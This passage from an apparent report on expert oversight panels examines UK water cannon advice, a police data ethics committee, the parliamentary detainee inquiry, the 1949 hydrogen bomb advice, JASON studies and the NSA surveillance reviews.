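After the riots of summer 2011, London's Metropolitan Police suggested using water cannon to deal with disorder. Police in Northern Ireland already had them, but no force in Great Britain had used them. In May 2013 chief constables agreed to seek authorisation for all 43 forces in England and Wales. They had in mind three second-hand Wasserwerfer 9000 vehicles from the German police, all more than 20 years old.

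The committee gave an interim opinion in November 2013, while the vehicles were still in Germany. Shaw (2014), the chief constable who made the application, quoted 13 of its recommendations in a letter and answered each. The members asked how hard the jets hit compared with the Northern Irish ones. They worried that the German jets could strike people at much closer range, and asked what a rear-mounted cannon was for. They also thought it would be "inappropriate" to introduce the vehicles while the training and guidance documents were so immature.

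Shaw replied that engineers could limit the angle of the jets so they struck no closer than 12.4 metres, as in Northern Ireland. The police would remove the rear cannon, and new training material covered how the jets cause injuries. He then asked the committee for a revised statement by the end of June 2014. The German police wanted signed contracts by the end of July, so the home secretary would have to announce her decision before Parliament's summer break. If the committee couldn't revise its statement in time, he wanted to discuss how to record its views on the progress so far.

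The home secretary, Theresa May, did not decide that summer. Statewatch's *UK: Decision on use of water cannon put on hold* reported that the medical and scientific issues had to be clarified first. London bought the water cannon anyway. BBC News' *Police water cannon use rejected by home secretary* reported that they cost £218,000, or £328,883 including transport, refits, maintenance and training.

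Home Office engineers reported on the refitted vehicles in February 2015, and Dstl (2015) reviewed the evidence for the committee. One vehicle's pump needed a tamper-proof seal to show that nobody had overridden its pressure limit. The three vehicles performed differently enough that crews would have to train on the one they would operate. The comparison with Northern Ireland was based on one cannon on one vehicle. The officers aiming the jets learned what injuries the jets could cause, but Dstl found no written evidence that they learned when firing would be unreasonable. Dstl's scientists thought simple modifications, training or better paperwork could deal with the remaining vehicle faults. The committee sent its final statement to May in March.

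### How much the medical advice decided

May refused authorisation on 15 July 2015 and gave three reasons in *Home Secretary's oral statement on water cannon*, only one of which drew on the committee's work. She told Parliament that the machines, as built and used as intended, were unlikely to cause serious or life-threatening injuries. But they could still fracture a spine, cause concussion or damage eyes, and a similar model had blinded a 66-year-old protester in Stuttgart. The committee's final assessment had also found 67 outstanding issues that the police would need to address before deployment.

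Her other reasons came largely from the police. They had admitted in their application that water cannon were of limited use against fast-moving disorder. Chief constables, whom she had consulted separately, added that the vehicles might attract crowds and usually needed plenty of notice. Some also warned that water cannon could be counterproductive in places where people already mistrusted the police. May thought water cannon put the tradition of policing by consent at risk.

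May did not tell Parliament that the committee had advised her to refuse. A home secretary who wanted water cannon could have authorised them on condition that the police dealt with all 67 issues. Six days after May's statement, London's deputy mayor for policing, Stephen Greenhalgh, claimed that the police had already done so. The London Assembly's *Home Secretary wrong on water cannon, says Deputy Mayor* (2015) quotes him as saying that calling the machines unsafe "would be to mislead" Londoners. He was hardly neutral, since his office had approved the purchase, but even if he was right, May's other two reasons still applied.

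Other people also wanted May to refuse the purchase. A committee of the London Assembly (2015) had found no convincing argument for it. Campaigners had flown the man blinded in Stuttgart to London to speak, according to openDemocracy's *Water cannon decision a welcome step*. Boris Johnson, the mayor who had backed the water cannon, was also May's rival to be the next Conservative leader. A writer for Vice doubted that concern for protesters explained the refusal, because May said nothing about deaths involving weapons the police already used.

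She might well have refused without any medical advice. The committee's influence is clearer on two smaller matters. According to Dstl, some of the modifications to the vehicles came directly from the committee's interim recommendations. The unresolved medical questions also gave May a reason to let Shaw's deadline pass. She therefore decided a year later, when she had the test results and the chief constables' letters and no longer had a contract to consider.

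### Who does the work now

The officer who reviewed SACMILL for the Ministry of Defence in 2014 recommended keeping it, and thought bringing the work in-house would be "self-defeating" because independence was its main benefit. The ministry closed it in November 2025 because, according to its *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (2026), it "no longer required advice" from the committee after a review. The closure was part of a wider effort to reduce duplication and return policy oversight to ministers. When a member of parliament asked about publication of the review, the minister gave no date, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms closure of less lethal weapons advisory body*.

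The work has moved to the Home Office, which had been the old committee's main customer. The framework document for its new Medical Implications of Less-Lethal Weapons Expert Committee (MILLWEC) dates from October 2025. By April 2026 MILLWEC had a chair, the intensive care specialist Charles Deakin, and members from trauma surgery, emergency medicine and criminology, according to its *Membership* (2026). That page names every member and says that minutes will be published, whereas by 2014 only one of SACMILL's members had chosen to be identified.

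There may be a gap in the review of weapons for military use. SACMILL had advised on three weapons for British forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. In its statement, the ministry does not say who would review such a weapon now.

### Data ethics in the West Midlands

Oswald and colleagues spent six months studying the West Midlands committee. They read its published minutes and papers and interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six police and lab staff, and ten representatives of community groups. They also looked at two of the lab's tools, but confidentiality rules kept them from seeing a third. Oswald chairs the committee, and another of the researchers sits on it. Colleagues with no link to the committee chose the interviewees from the committee and the lab and analysed their interviews, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

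By July 2024 the committee had met 20 times and usually discussed several projects at a meeting. Although it reviews projects individually, it is not possible to say reliably how many it sent back, changed or stopped, because no public document systematically records what the force did with its advice. One member recalled that the committee's internal tracker listed "numerous projects that did not continue", but another called the trackers imperfect.

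The best-known project to be dropped was Most Serious Violence, part of a national police programme. It was meant to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence in the next two years. A police interviewee said the team kept bringing the committee a figure of 54%, and the committee kept replying that this wasn't good enough. The team then found a coding error, and the true figure was much lower. The interviewee said the police shelved the project "partly" because of the committee. The coding error might have ended the project anyway, but the committee had objected before anyone knew about the error.

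The evidence is better in the case of a model that predicts which known offenders will move on to very harmful crimes. Members worried about its use of stop-and-search data, since police stop some ethnic groups far more than others. The lab removed records of searches that had found nothing, and its briefing papers confirm the change. A police interviewee said the model remained just as accurate. Members also asked whether the remaining data could indirectly reveal someone's ethnicity, so the lab tested the data and reported that they could not.

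A third claim about the same model is weaker. The minutes and papers suggest that the original model already excluded suspects who had not been charged, although one member credited the committee with that limit. In 2022 an internal evaluation recommended adding data on suspects. The committee was uneasy about this, and the two sides were still discussing it in June 2024.

Some of the committee's influence came before a project reached it. A member of the lab's staff described telling colleagues that the lab was "not really prepared to stand in front of" the committee with the proposal as they had worded it. Researchers found the same deterrent effect in parliamentary committees, but here the account comes from someone inside the organisation who did the deterring.

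### What limited the members

Members often didn't know what the police would do with a model's output. At a meeting in July 2021 they complained that they could hardly judge a model's ethics without knowing how officers would use it. The lab's data scientists couldn't always tell them, because operational officers decided that. In March 2024 the chair was still asking whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024).

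Members also heard too little about a tool once it was in use. No rule required the lab to bring a live project back to them, and updates were ad hoc. One member hoped that projects they no longer heard about were not quietly going ahead, but "wouldn't want to put my house on it".

The technical papers were hard for volunteers to follow, and the offender model shows what they could miss. In an evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022, the model's accuracy was 92%, but its precision was only 38%, meaning that only 38% of the people it flagged went on to commit the harmful crime. Few offenders do, so a model can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The lab's figures would fit a group of 1,000 offenders in which about 54 went on to commit such crimes. The model would flag about 107 people, 41 of them correctly and 66 wrongly.

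The committee received this evaluation in November 2022. Precision had fallen since the first tests, but the minutes of that meeting and later ones record no comment on the fall. The lab cautioned that the model was hard to assess because few people had moved on to such crimes in the period. A rebuilt version did better in early tests.

The lab's staff also complained that they waited outside while the committee deliberated, and then sometimes received a standard recommendation with no explanation. They occasionally misread the minutes and worked on the wrong concern. Oswald and colleagues recommended that the committee give reasons, call live projects back for review, record the effect of its advice and publish an annual report. By 2024/25 the force had a Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, which produced an annual report.

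### Why a specific question is harder to ignore

If a panel advises that weapons should be "governable", nobody can later identify the day the ministry ignored that advice. It is easier to show that a ministry ignored an unsealed pump, because the seal is either fitted or not, and the list recording that it was missing is dated. If May had authorised the water cannon and a jet had then blinded someone in London, the injured person's lawyers would probably have started with the 67 outstanding issues.

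The 2014 reviewer noted that SACMILL's advice was not binding, but warned that injuries from a weapon without a supportive statement could embarrass ministers and might lead to legal action. He also thought that independent advice "protects" the government from accusations of collusion over such weapons, which is close to what Boswell calls the legitimising use of experts. The government's wish for this protection gave the committee its leverage, because a critical statement offers none and makes matters worse for a minister who goes ahead, by proving that the minister knew of the risk.

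It also helped that the decision-maker did not own the project. The police wanted the water cannon and London had paid for them, but May lost nothing by refusing. In the West Midlands, the chief constable decides on tools that his own force has built, and no outside authority has to approve them. If he goes against the committee's advice, he faces little more than embarrassment when the minutes of its meetings are published online.

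Even so, one police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused while people waited for permission that the committee had no power to give. The interviewee saw this as a confusion of roles, and formally it was. It also suggests that a routine review can gain some of the force of a veto simply because staff don't want to go ahead without it.

### Delay, narrow questions and missing cases

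The usual complaint about such reviews is delay. SACMILL aimed to meet only twice a year, and both the Home Office and the committee told the 2014 reviewer that this was a constraint. He suggested two extra meetings a year at about six weeks' notice. The water cannon decision took 16 months from the formal request, but the committee caused little of that delay. The vehicles reached Britain only in summer 2014 and then needed refitting and testing. The committee delivered its statement about a month after the engineers reported. Shaw had pressed for an answer by the end of June 2014, a deadline that came from a purchase contract, but there were no refitted vehicles to assess by then. A review will seem slow to a sponsor that requests it just before signing a contract.

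A more serious objection is that reviewing one device at a time can miss the combined effect of all the devices. SACMILL could say how a jet of water might injure someone, but not whether British police should use water cannon on crowds at all. In the West Midlands, a discussion of one model involving drones turned to whether police should use drones. A police interviewee objected that the chief constable had already decided that question.

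Part of the answer is that a narrow question can match the expertise of the people answering it. Trauma surgeons are experts on spinal fractures but not on policing by consent, and May sought advice on that from other people. This works only if somebody asks the wider question. The West Midlands members had good reason to ask it themselves, since their terms of reference required them to consider whether a use of data was necessary and proportionate, and they could hardly do so without discussing what the police meant to do with the data.

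Sponsors can also choose what to submit. The West Midlands lab decides which projects to bring, and the minutes don't record those it leaves out. The weapons procedure is better protected, because police need the home secretary's authorisation before using a new less-lethal weapon, and something as large as a water cannon is hard to hide. But this protection depends on what counts as a weapon. In 2014 the police and the Home Office classed irritant sprays as "protective equipment", so they fell outside SACMILL's remit, although a separate government committee assessed their toxicity. The reviewer thought there was a clear argument for reclassifying them. A rule covering anything officers use to hurt or incapacitate people would have included the sprays regardless of how they were classified.

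## Access to secret information

SACMILL could assess the water cannon because government engineers had measured the jets and given it the results. A panel that advises on secret work depends even more on access to documents, systems and people. This access has at least five parts, and a panel that lacks one of them can miss what it needs.

### The parts of access

The first is a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret material. Without it, members have to rely on leaks and declassified papers, and an official who tells them more may be committing a crime. A clearance makes it legal to show members secret documents but doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

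A panel that can only request documents has to know which ones to request, which is hard when even the titles are secret. A right of access to the files deals with that problem, but the files will have gaps, because people working under pressure keep poor records and seldom write down why they ignored a warning. So a panel also needs the power to question staff, including junior staff, since the head of an agency may know only what others have reported to them.

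Part-time members can't read tens of thousands of pages or check a computer simulation by themselves. Without their own technical staff, they have to take much of a briefing on trust, or they may miss its significance, as the West Midlands committee seems to have done with its model's falling precision.

The last part is the freedom to choose what to examine. A panel without this freedom can answer unimportant questions well but never see the plans for something like the Ministry of Defence's digital targeting web.

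### The witnesses the government withheld

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has most of these features. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament and oversee MI5, the foreign intelligence service SIS (MI6) and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ. They routinely see highly classified material and set their own programme. Since 2013 the agencies have had to give the committee the information it asks for unless a minister refuses.

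In December 2013 the government asked the committee to take over an unfinished inquiry by a retired judge, Sir Peter Gibson. The inquiry covered British involvement in the mistreatment of prisoners, most of them in American custody, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also covered rendition, the transfer of prisoners between countries outside normal legal procedures. The committee agreed on condition that it received everything Gibson had seen and that the government supplied staff.

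For its report *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018), the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament reviewed 30,000 documents, requested and reviewed another 10,000, and heard 50 hours of oral evidence. Its staff spent 30,000 hours on the work, or roughly 17 years for one full-time person.

The files revealed 232 cases in which British personnel had apparently kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services when they knew or suspected mistreatment, or should have suspected it. In three cases SIS or MI5 had paid, or offered to pay, towards a rendition. The committee counted 38 cases in 2002 alone of officers witnessing or hearing about mistreatment, although the agencies had described early reports of American mistreatment as isolated incidents. Each case may have looked isolated to the officer concerned, but head offices had received reports of all of them. The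 committee did not have this material when it reported on detainees in 2005 and on rendition in 2007.

The files were less helpful on why head offices had been so slow to react. The offices might have deliberately ignored the reports to protect the flow of American intelligence, but the committee found no document showing such a policy. It thought the evidence pointed to a junior partner uncomfortable about complaining to its host. By July 2016 it had decided it could learn more only by questioning people who had been there. It asked for 23 witnesses from SIS and planned to ask for a similar number from MI5.

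That September the government replied that the committee could not question officers who had been junior at the time. It cited an agreement under which the committee takes evidence from "senior officials", although many of the officers had since become senior. In January 2017 Theresa May, by then prime minister, also excluded anyone who had been subject to civil or criminal proceedings, because she was unsure how far the law protected them as witnesses. The committee thought the 2013 Act protected them well enough.

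These two restrictions left the committee with four witnesses. They could not discuss specific operations or fill gaps in the timeline, and the committee could not quote them. In March 2017 the committee asked May to reconsider and got no answer. It decided it could not produce a credible report on these terms, ended the inquiry and published its provisional findings in June 2018.

There is a reasonable case for protecting junior officers, who worked under great pressure with little guidance. But the ban on discussing operations is hard to justify, because the members were already reading the files on them. Four days after the committee published its report, Sir Alan Duncan, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that it was increasingly doubtful whether anything useful could be added, according to Hansard's *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018). Duncan had sat on the committee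 until July 2016, the month it asked for the witnesses.

The government did not cause every gap. The Independent complained that missing witnesses had let politicians escape "relatively unscathed". Jack Straw, foreign secretary for much of the period, said in Kingsley Napley's *Statement on the Intelligence and Security Committee Reports* (2018) that he would have been pleased to give evidence but the committee had never invited him.

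The inquiry still had an effect. On the day the report was published, May invited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance, to propose improvements to the guidance on detainees. The commissioner's office confirmed this (IPCO, 2018), and the government replaced the guidance the following year. Documents alone showed that the rules needed changing, but not who had known what or why they had carried on. Publication was not the obstacle in this case, though it was when the government delayed the same committee's report on Russia.

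### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The General Advisory Committee had much better access, but the decision went entirely against its advice. It advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons. Its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and several other members had worked on them. After the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super".

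Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the commission's intelligence staff. The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed an all-out effort for several reasons:

- **Feasibility.** An atomic bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, another form. Nothing short of a full test could show whether a design worked. The members still gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years.
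- **Military value.** The bomb would have hundreds of times the power of existing ones and would devastate hundreds of square miles. Smaller versions seemed uneconomical. If the Soviet Union used a Super, the existing American stockpile could retaliate with comparable effect.
- **Morality.** Using it would mean "a decision to slaughter a vast number of civilians", and it might become a weapon of genocide.

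Six members of the committee wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the bomb, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. The committee still supported atomic weapons, and asked for more effort on those for battlefield use and for studies of how to produce more bomb material.

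The commissioners split three to two against the Super and passed the question to President Harry Truman. They normally decided on new weapons themselves, after consulting the Defense Department, but wrote that this problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission", as the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records. Lewis Strauss, one of the dissenting commissioners, then urged Truman to go ahead. The Joint Chiefs argued that the United States could not tolerate a Soviet monopoly of the weapon. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied for the Super, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's committee on atomic energy.

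Truman asked the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, for a recommendation. They advised him to proceed, although Lilienthal had strong misgivings. On 31 January 1950 they met Truman for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told that they could, and announced that the commission would continue work on it.

The committee's technical caution was sound. Ten months after the committee reported, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos still could not say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible, according to the laboratory's *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950). A new design by Teller and Stanislaw Ulam showed in 1951 that one was, and Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. The United States tested its first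 hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Even so, the former weapons scientist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct.

But knowing the physics was little help with Truman's question, which was about the Russians. The committee thought existing bombs would deter them, but generals and diplomats considered themselves better judges of that. The committee advised the commission, and once the commission had passed the decision to Truman, the committee's opponents could reach him at least as easily as it could. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy, but its own report stayed secret until 1974, so it could not appeal to the public either.

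The panel's wording was not entirely consistent. Its members unanimously opposed an all-out effort "at the present moment", but the majority wrote in an annex that nobody should ever produce the bomb. At the 1954 hearing that cost Oppenheimer his clearance, a lawyer asked him whether the annex had opposed only a crash programme. "No. It opposed the program," he replied, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

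### JASON and the bombing of North Vietnam

JASON, founded in 1960, is a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances who advise the US government, largely through summer studies. It selects its own members, so officials can't fill it with people they expect to agree with them. The Pentagon tried to end its contract in 2019, however. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency funded JASON's studies as a block, and JASON chose topics after hearing briefings. Seymour Deitchman, a defence analyst who worked on the 1966 study, knew of no topic that the Pentagon had turned down.

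In *An Insider's Account*, Deitchman recalls that the seemingly endless bombing of North Vietnam troubled members, who hoped to find a way out. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara welcomed a study. That summer the members examined whether the bombing was working, whether a barrier could block the supply routes to the south, and whether nuclear weapons could close the mountain passes. Deitchman wrote nearly 40 years later and cautions that his memory may be wrong in places.

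The scientists concluded that planners had overestimated the effects of bombing and underestimated how well North Vietnam would recover. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) quotes the Pentagon's secret history of the war, which credited the study with a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence in McNamara's mind". But John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistant secretaries, complained that the data were too poor to show whether he had a winning strategy, and seemed to regard this as the study's failure.

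McNamara liked the barrier even after the scientists told him it had about a one in twenty chance of success. In October 1966 he recommended building it for about $1 billion and stabilising the bombing campaign (*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*).

JASON doesn't deserve all the credit for the barrier. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had suggested one to McNaughton that January. McNamara was also disappointed by that summer's air strikes on North Vietnam's fuel stores, which both the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency judged a failure by September. But JASON's scientists turned a suggestion into a design with sensors and mines, which McNamara adopted within weeks. The military did install sensors, and Deitchman says they were valuable at the siege of Khe Sanh in 1968. JASON had hoped the barrier would help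 to end the bombing, but the bombing continued alongside it.

JASON's second bombing study, in December 1967, was blunter. It found that the bombing had had "no measurable effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the south, and that the country was a stronger military power than before. By then McNamara was due to leave office. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, describing that year's arguments over bombing, calls the military's influence on an administration in wartime "disproportionate". President Lyndon Johnson restricted the bombing in March 1968, but the Tet offensive, a huge communist attack two months earlier, is enough to explain his decision.

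The evidence on the nuclear study is weaker still. The study concluded that starting to use nuclear weapons could hurt the United States more than its enemies. Deitchman heard no more talk of nuclear weapons in Vietnam after he returned to the Pentagon that autumn, and infers that McNamara had stopped it. But his interviewer, Peter Hayes, pointed out that military planners considered them again during the siege of Khe Sanh.

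### How long a bomb core lasts

JASON's best-known finding on nuclear weapons concerned the lifetime of the pit, the plutonium core of a weapon's first stage. Plutonium damages its own structure as it decays, and officials had estimated that pits would last at least 45 to 60 years. Most American warheads dated from the 1970s and 1980s, so the government might soon have had to replace their pits. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories were working on a new estimate, and Congress required JASON to review their work, according to a 2006 press release from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme.

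Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, the public version of JASON's report, describe how the review worked. NNSA set six questions, and the laboratories briefed JASON repeatedly between July 2004 and June 2006 on old nuclear tests, experiments and simulations. The laboratories compared each weapon's margin *M*, the amount by which its first stage should exceed the yield it needs to set off the second, with the uncertainty *U* in that margin. A pit reaches the end of its life when the margin has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty. If the margin starts at *M₀* and falls by a known amount *S* each year, while the uncertainty stays at *U₀*, the lifetime is:

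*T* = (*M₀* − *U₀*) / *S*

For example, a hypothetical weapon that has a margin of 3 units and an uncertainty of 1, and loses 0.02 units of margin a year, would have a pit lifetime of 100 years. If the margin were only 1.2 units, the pit would last 10 years, even though the plutonium aged at the same rate. Hemley and colleagues therefore treated the weaker designs as a problem of margins and uncertainties already present when the weapons were new.

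They found that most pit types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that remedies for the others had been proposed or were under way. The laboratories had put the minimum lifetime of most pits at 85 years, according to *Plutonium Aging Gracefully* (2019), Livermore's account of the research.

The finding came during a dispute over NNSA's plan to develop the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design meant to be easier to build and to certify without nuclear tests. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* quotes one critic who wrote that the plutonium results "obliterate the chief rationale" for the new warhead. But NNSA also feared that many small changes to old warheads would gradually reduce confidence in them.

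In 2007 the Senate Appropriations Committee cited "new evidence" that existing warheads would last decades longer than expected, and said such evidence should inform the decision on a new warhead. It offered $66 million of the $88 million requested, enough only for design and cost studies, according to Nukes of Hazard's *Nuclear Programs Language from Report on Senate FY2008 Energy and Water Appropriations* (2007). The House Appropriations Committee (2007) offered nothing. It expected the existing stockpile to last well over two to three decades, but objected mainly that the administration had no nuclear strategy to justify a new warhead. Congress gave NNSA no money for the warhead that year, and the Obama administration cancelled the programme in 2009.

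JASON's finding therefore helped opponents who had other strong reasons, because it made delay look safe. Unlike the hydrogen bomb report, it also reached a second decision-maker, Congress, which had ordered the review. Congress evidently trusted the group, since the House committee also had it review the new warhead's design.

Later advice from JASON instead supported making new plutonium pits. In 2018 a Senate committee asked for a new study of how pits age, but NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed to start with a short update. In the resulting 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress, JASON found no impending problem. It wrote that the laboratories had "briefly presented" their research plan and that a detailed assessment would need more information. JASON nonetheless urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible", as insurance, because new facilities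 would take so long to build. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA used the letter to help justify its plan to make at least 80 pits a year.

Congress then commissioned a full study. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that present performance was not in question, but it recommended establishing the ability to make pits. A copy of the summary released in July 2026 had JASON's findings blacked out. NNSA released a readable copy in August and has withheld the full report.

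### Is access necessary?

People who design oversight often say that access to secret information is necessary but not sufficient. The hydrogen bomb case shows that access is not sufficient, but for some purposes a panel needs only partial access.

| Case | What the panel could learn | Who chose the question | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Weapon designs, and briefings from military and intelligence officials | The Atomic Energy Commission | Truman went ahead |
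| Bombing study, 1966 | Pentagon briefings and data on the war | JASON, with McNamara's agreement | McNamara backed a barrier and a limit on bombing |
| Pit lifetimes, 2006 | Two years of laboratory briefings | Congress and NNSA | Opponents of the new warhead used the finding |
| Detainees, 2018 | 40,000 documents, but few people who had been there | The government and the committee | New guidance, but no settled account of responsibility |
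| Pit letter, 2019 | A short laboratory presentation | Congress, then narrowed by agreement | NNSA used it to support pit production |

A panel needs access to the particular facts that would settle a dispute. For pit lifetimes, only the laboratories had the necessary measurements, so no uncleared group could have given Congress a credible figure. In the detainee inquiry, newspapers and human rights groups had reported American mistreatment from early 2002 without any clearance, but secret files were needed to count the cases in which British officers were involved. Oppenheimer's committee could not have learned what Stalin would do if the United States held back, however much more access it had.

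### Do insiders come to agree with the organisation?

Some critics distrust cleared panels altogether. Members depend on the organisation for their information, can't test their ideas on uncleared colleagues, and may value being let in on secrets. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, described warning Henry Kissinger in 1968 that people with very high clearances stop learning from anyone who lacks them, because they keep wondering what that person would say if he knew what they know.

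The cases offer some support for this. Oppenheimer's committee opposed one bomb and asked for more work on others. JASON's members wanted the bombing to end and gave McNamara another way to fight the war. The parliamentary committee said it did not seek to blame individual officers. Its 2005 and 2007 reports missed a great deal, but weaker access could explain that as easily as sympathy for the agencies.

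However, Oppenheimer's committee does not seem to have been captured, since six of its members had careers tied to the atomic bomb and still told the government never to build the hydrogen bomb. JASON also compares well with the intelligence agencies, which were deeper inside the government. According to the Senate committee's study, the agencies apparently tended to adjust their estimates to the growing pressure for more bombing during the 1966 debate over bombing fuel stores. JASON's scientists had university jobs to go back to, and this independence may matter more than whether someone holds a clearance.

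Uncleared critics, however, can miss the scale of a problem. Researchers had spent years documenting Britain's part in rendition and had given evidence to the parliamentary committee. In The Conversation's *The stain of Britain's part in torture and rendition*, they wrote that the committee's reports were "much harder hitting than we had expected". The committee had also found more British involvement in prisoner abuse than they had been able to document from outside.

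## The right to publish and the duty to respond

Oppenheimer's committee could not take its case against the hydrogen bomb to the public, because its report was secret. A panel with the right to publish can release its findings without the consent of the organisation it examines. Publication does not stop anything by itself, but it can bring the findings to people or institutions with powers the panel lacks. A legislature can change the law, a court can rule a programme illegal, a customer can buy elsewhere, and a newspaper can make a minister explain.

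An organisation can weaken this power by helping to write the report, redacting it, delaying it or not replying to it. Congress created the first version of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 inside the president's office, and the White House extensively edited the board's first report to Congress. Eleven members of Congress recalled this in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellees* (2025), which supported two later board members whom President Donald Trump had dismissed. In 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency and required it to publish as much as secrecy rules allow. The board then had no members until August 2012, and its chairman, David Medine, took office in May 2013, a week before its biggest case began.

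### One board, two programmes

On 5 June 2013 The Guardian started publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed two programmes. In the first, phone companies gave the NSA daily records of nearly all their customers' calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. In the second, the NSA used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect the contents of calls and emails of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans. Within a week thirteen senators had asked the board to investigate both programmes and report publicly.

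The same five people examined both programmes with the same access, which included classified briefings, secret court opinions and a demonstration of the phone database. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (January 2014) found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

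The board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and treating every American's call records as "relevant" made the word meaningless. The companies had to hand over new records each day, although the law covered only records they already held. The law also authorised collection by the FBI, not the NSA. Three members wanted the government to end the programme and delete the database. The other two, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented.

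In the meantime, the board wanted tighter rules for searches. An analyst could start from a suspicious number and retrieve its contacts, then their contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, which the NSA called three "hops". The board asked the NSA to stop at two. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, this would reduce the numbers reached by a search from about a million to about 10,000.

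The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) followed in July and was much milder. The board found that the foreign-target programme had helped to uncover specific terrorist plots and that Congress had clearly authorised its core. Members worried about how many Americans' messages the NSA was picking up and about officials searching them by name, but their ten recommendations were mostly for better documentation, review and counting. Medine and Patricia Wald wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' messages, while Brand and Cook thought lighter rules would be enough. Kevin Bankston of the think tank New America called the first report a "bombshell" and the second "a dud" in *The PCLOB's New Report on NSA Surveillance is a Disappointment*.

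The members, their access and their right to publish were the same for both reports, so the evidence probably explains most of the difference. One programme had results to show and a legal basis that Congress had debated in public, and the other had neither. The second report may also have helped the first, because a board that condemned every programme would have been easy to dismiss.

### Who ended the bulk collection?

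The board briefed White House staff on its tentative conclusions on 5 December 2013, sent a near-final draft on 3 January and met President Barack Obama on 8 January. On 17 January, six days before the report came out, Obama announced that he would end the phone programme in its existing form. According to the White House, the NSA would immediately stop at two hops and would need a judge's approval before a search, except in an emergency. Requiring approval beforehand was stricter than the board's proposal, under which a court would review searches afterwards.

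Publication therefore came too late to cause the announcement, though Obama knew the board would publish. The board's private advice may have contributed, but the White House cited another panel, the President's Review Group, which had recommended in December that the government stop holding the records itself.

Obama also kept the collection going while he asked Congress for a replacement. In January 2015 the board published its first review of progress. The first entry, the call to end the programme, was marked "not implemented", and EFF, a digital rights group, thought it was the most striking. The board pointed out that the administration could end the programme at any time without Congress.

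The published report was more useful to other people. Within two days, EFF's lawyers filed it as an exhibit in a federal lawsuit. The chairman presented its findings to a House committee on 4 February (Medine, *Statement of David Medine*, 2014), and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the report eight days later (*The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2014). In the 2015 debates, senators who wanted reform quoted the board on how little the records had achieved. That May, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The court cited the report, and its reasoning was close to the board's.

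Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection that November. It is hard to give the board much credit for that. Without Snowden, the public would not have known about the programme, and the board's members had chosen Section 702 as a priority before the leaks. The Review Group had already made a similar recommendation, and the expiry date forced Congress to make a decision. The board contributed a detailed legal argument and a judgement of the programme's value from people who had read the secret files. An earlier version of the bill had fallen two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate, so persuading a few senators could have mattered, but there is no good evidence that the board's argument did so.

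The new law was also closer to Obama's plan than to the board's. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request records within two hops of a suspect, whereas the board's majority had thought the government's other legal powers would be enough. The NSA gave up the replacement programme in early 2019.

### What the follow-up reviews counted

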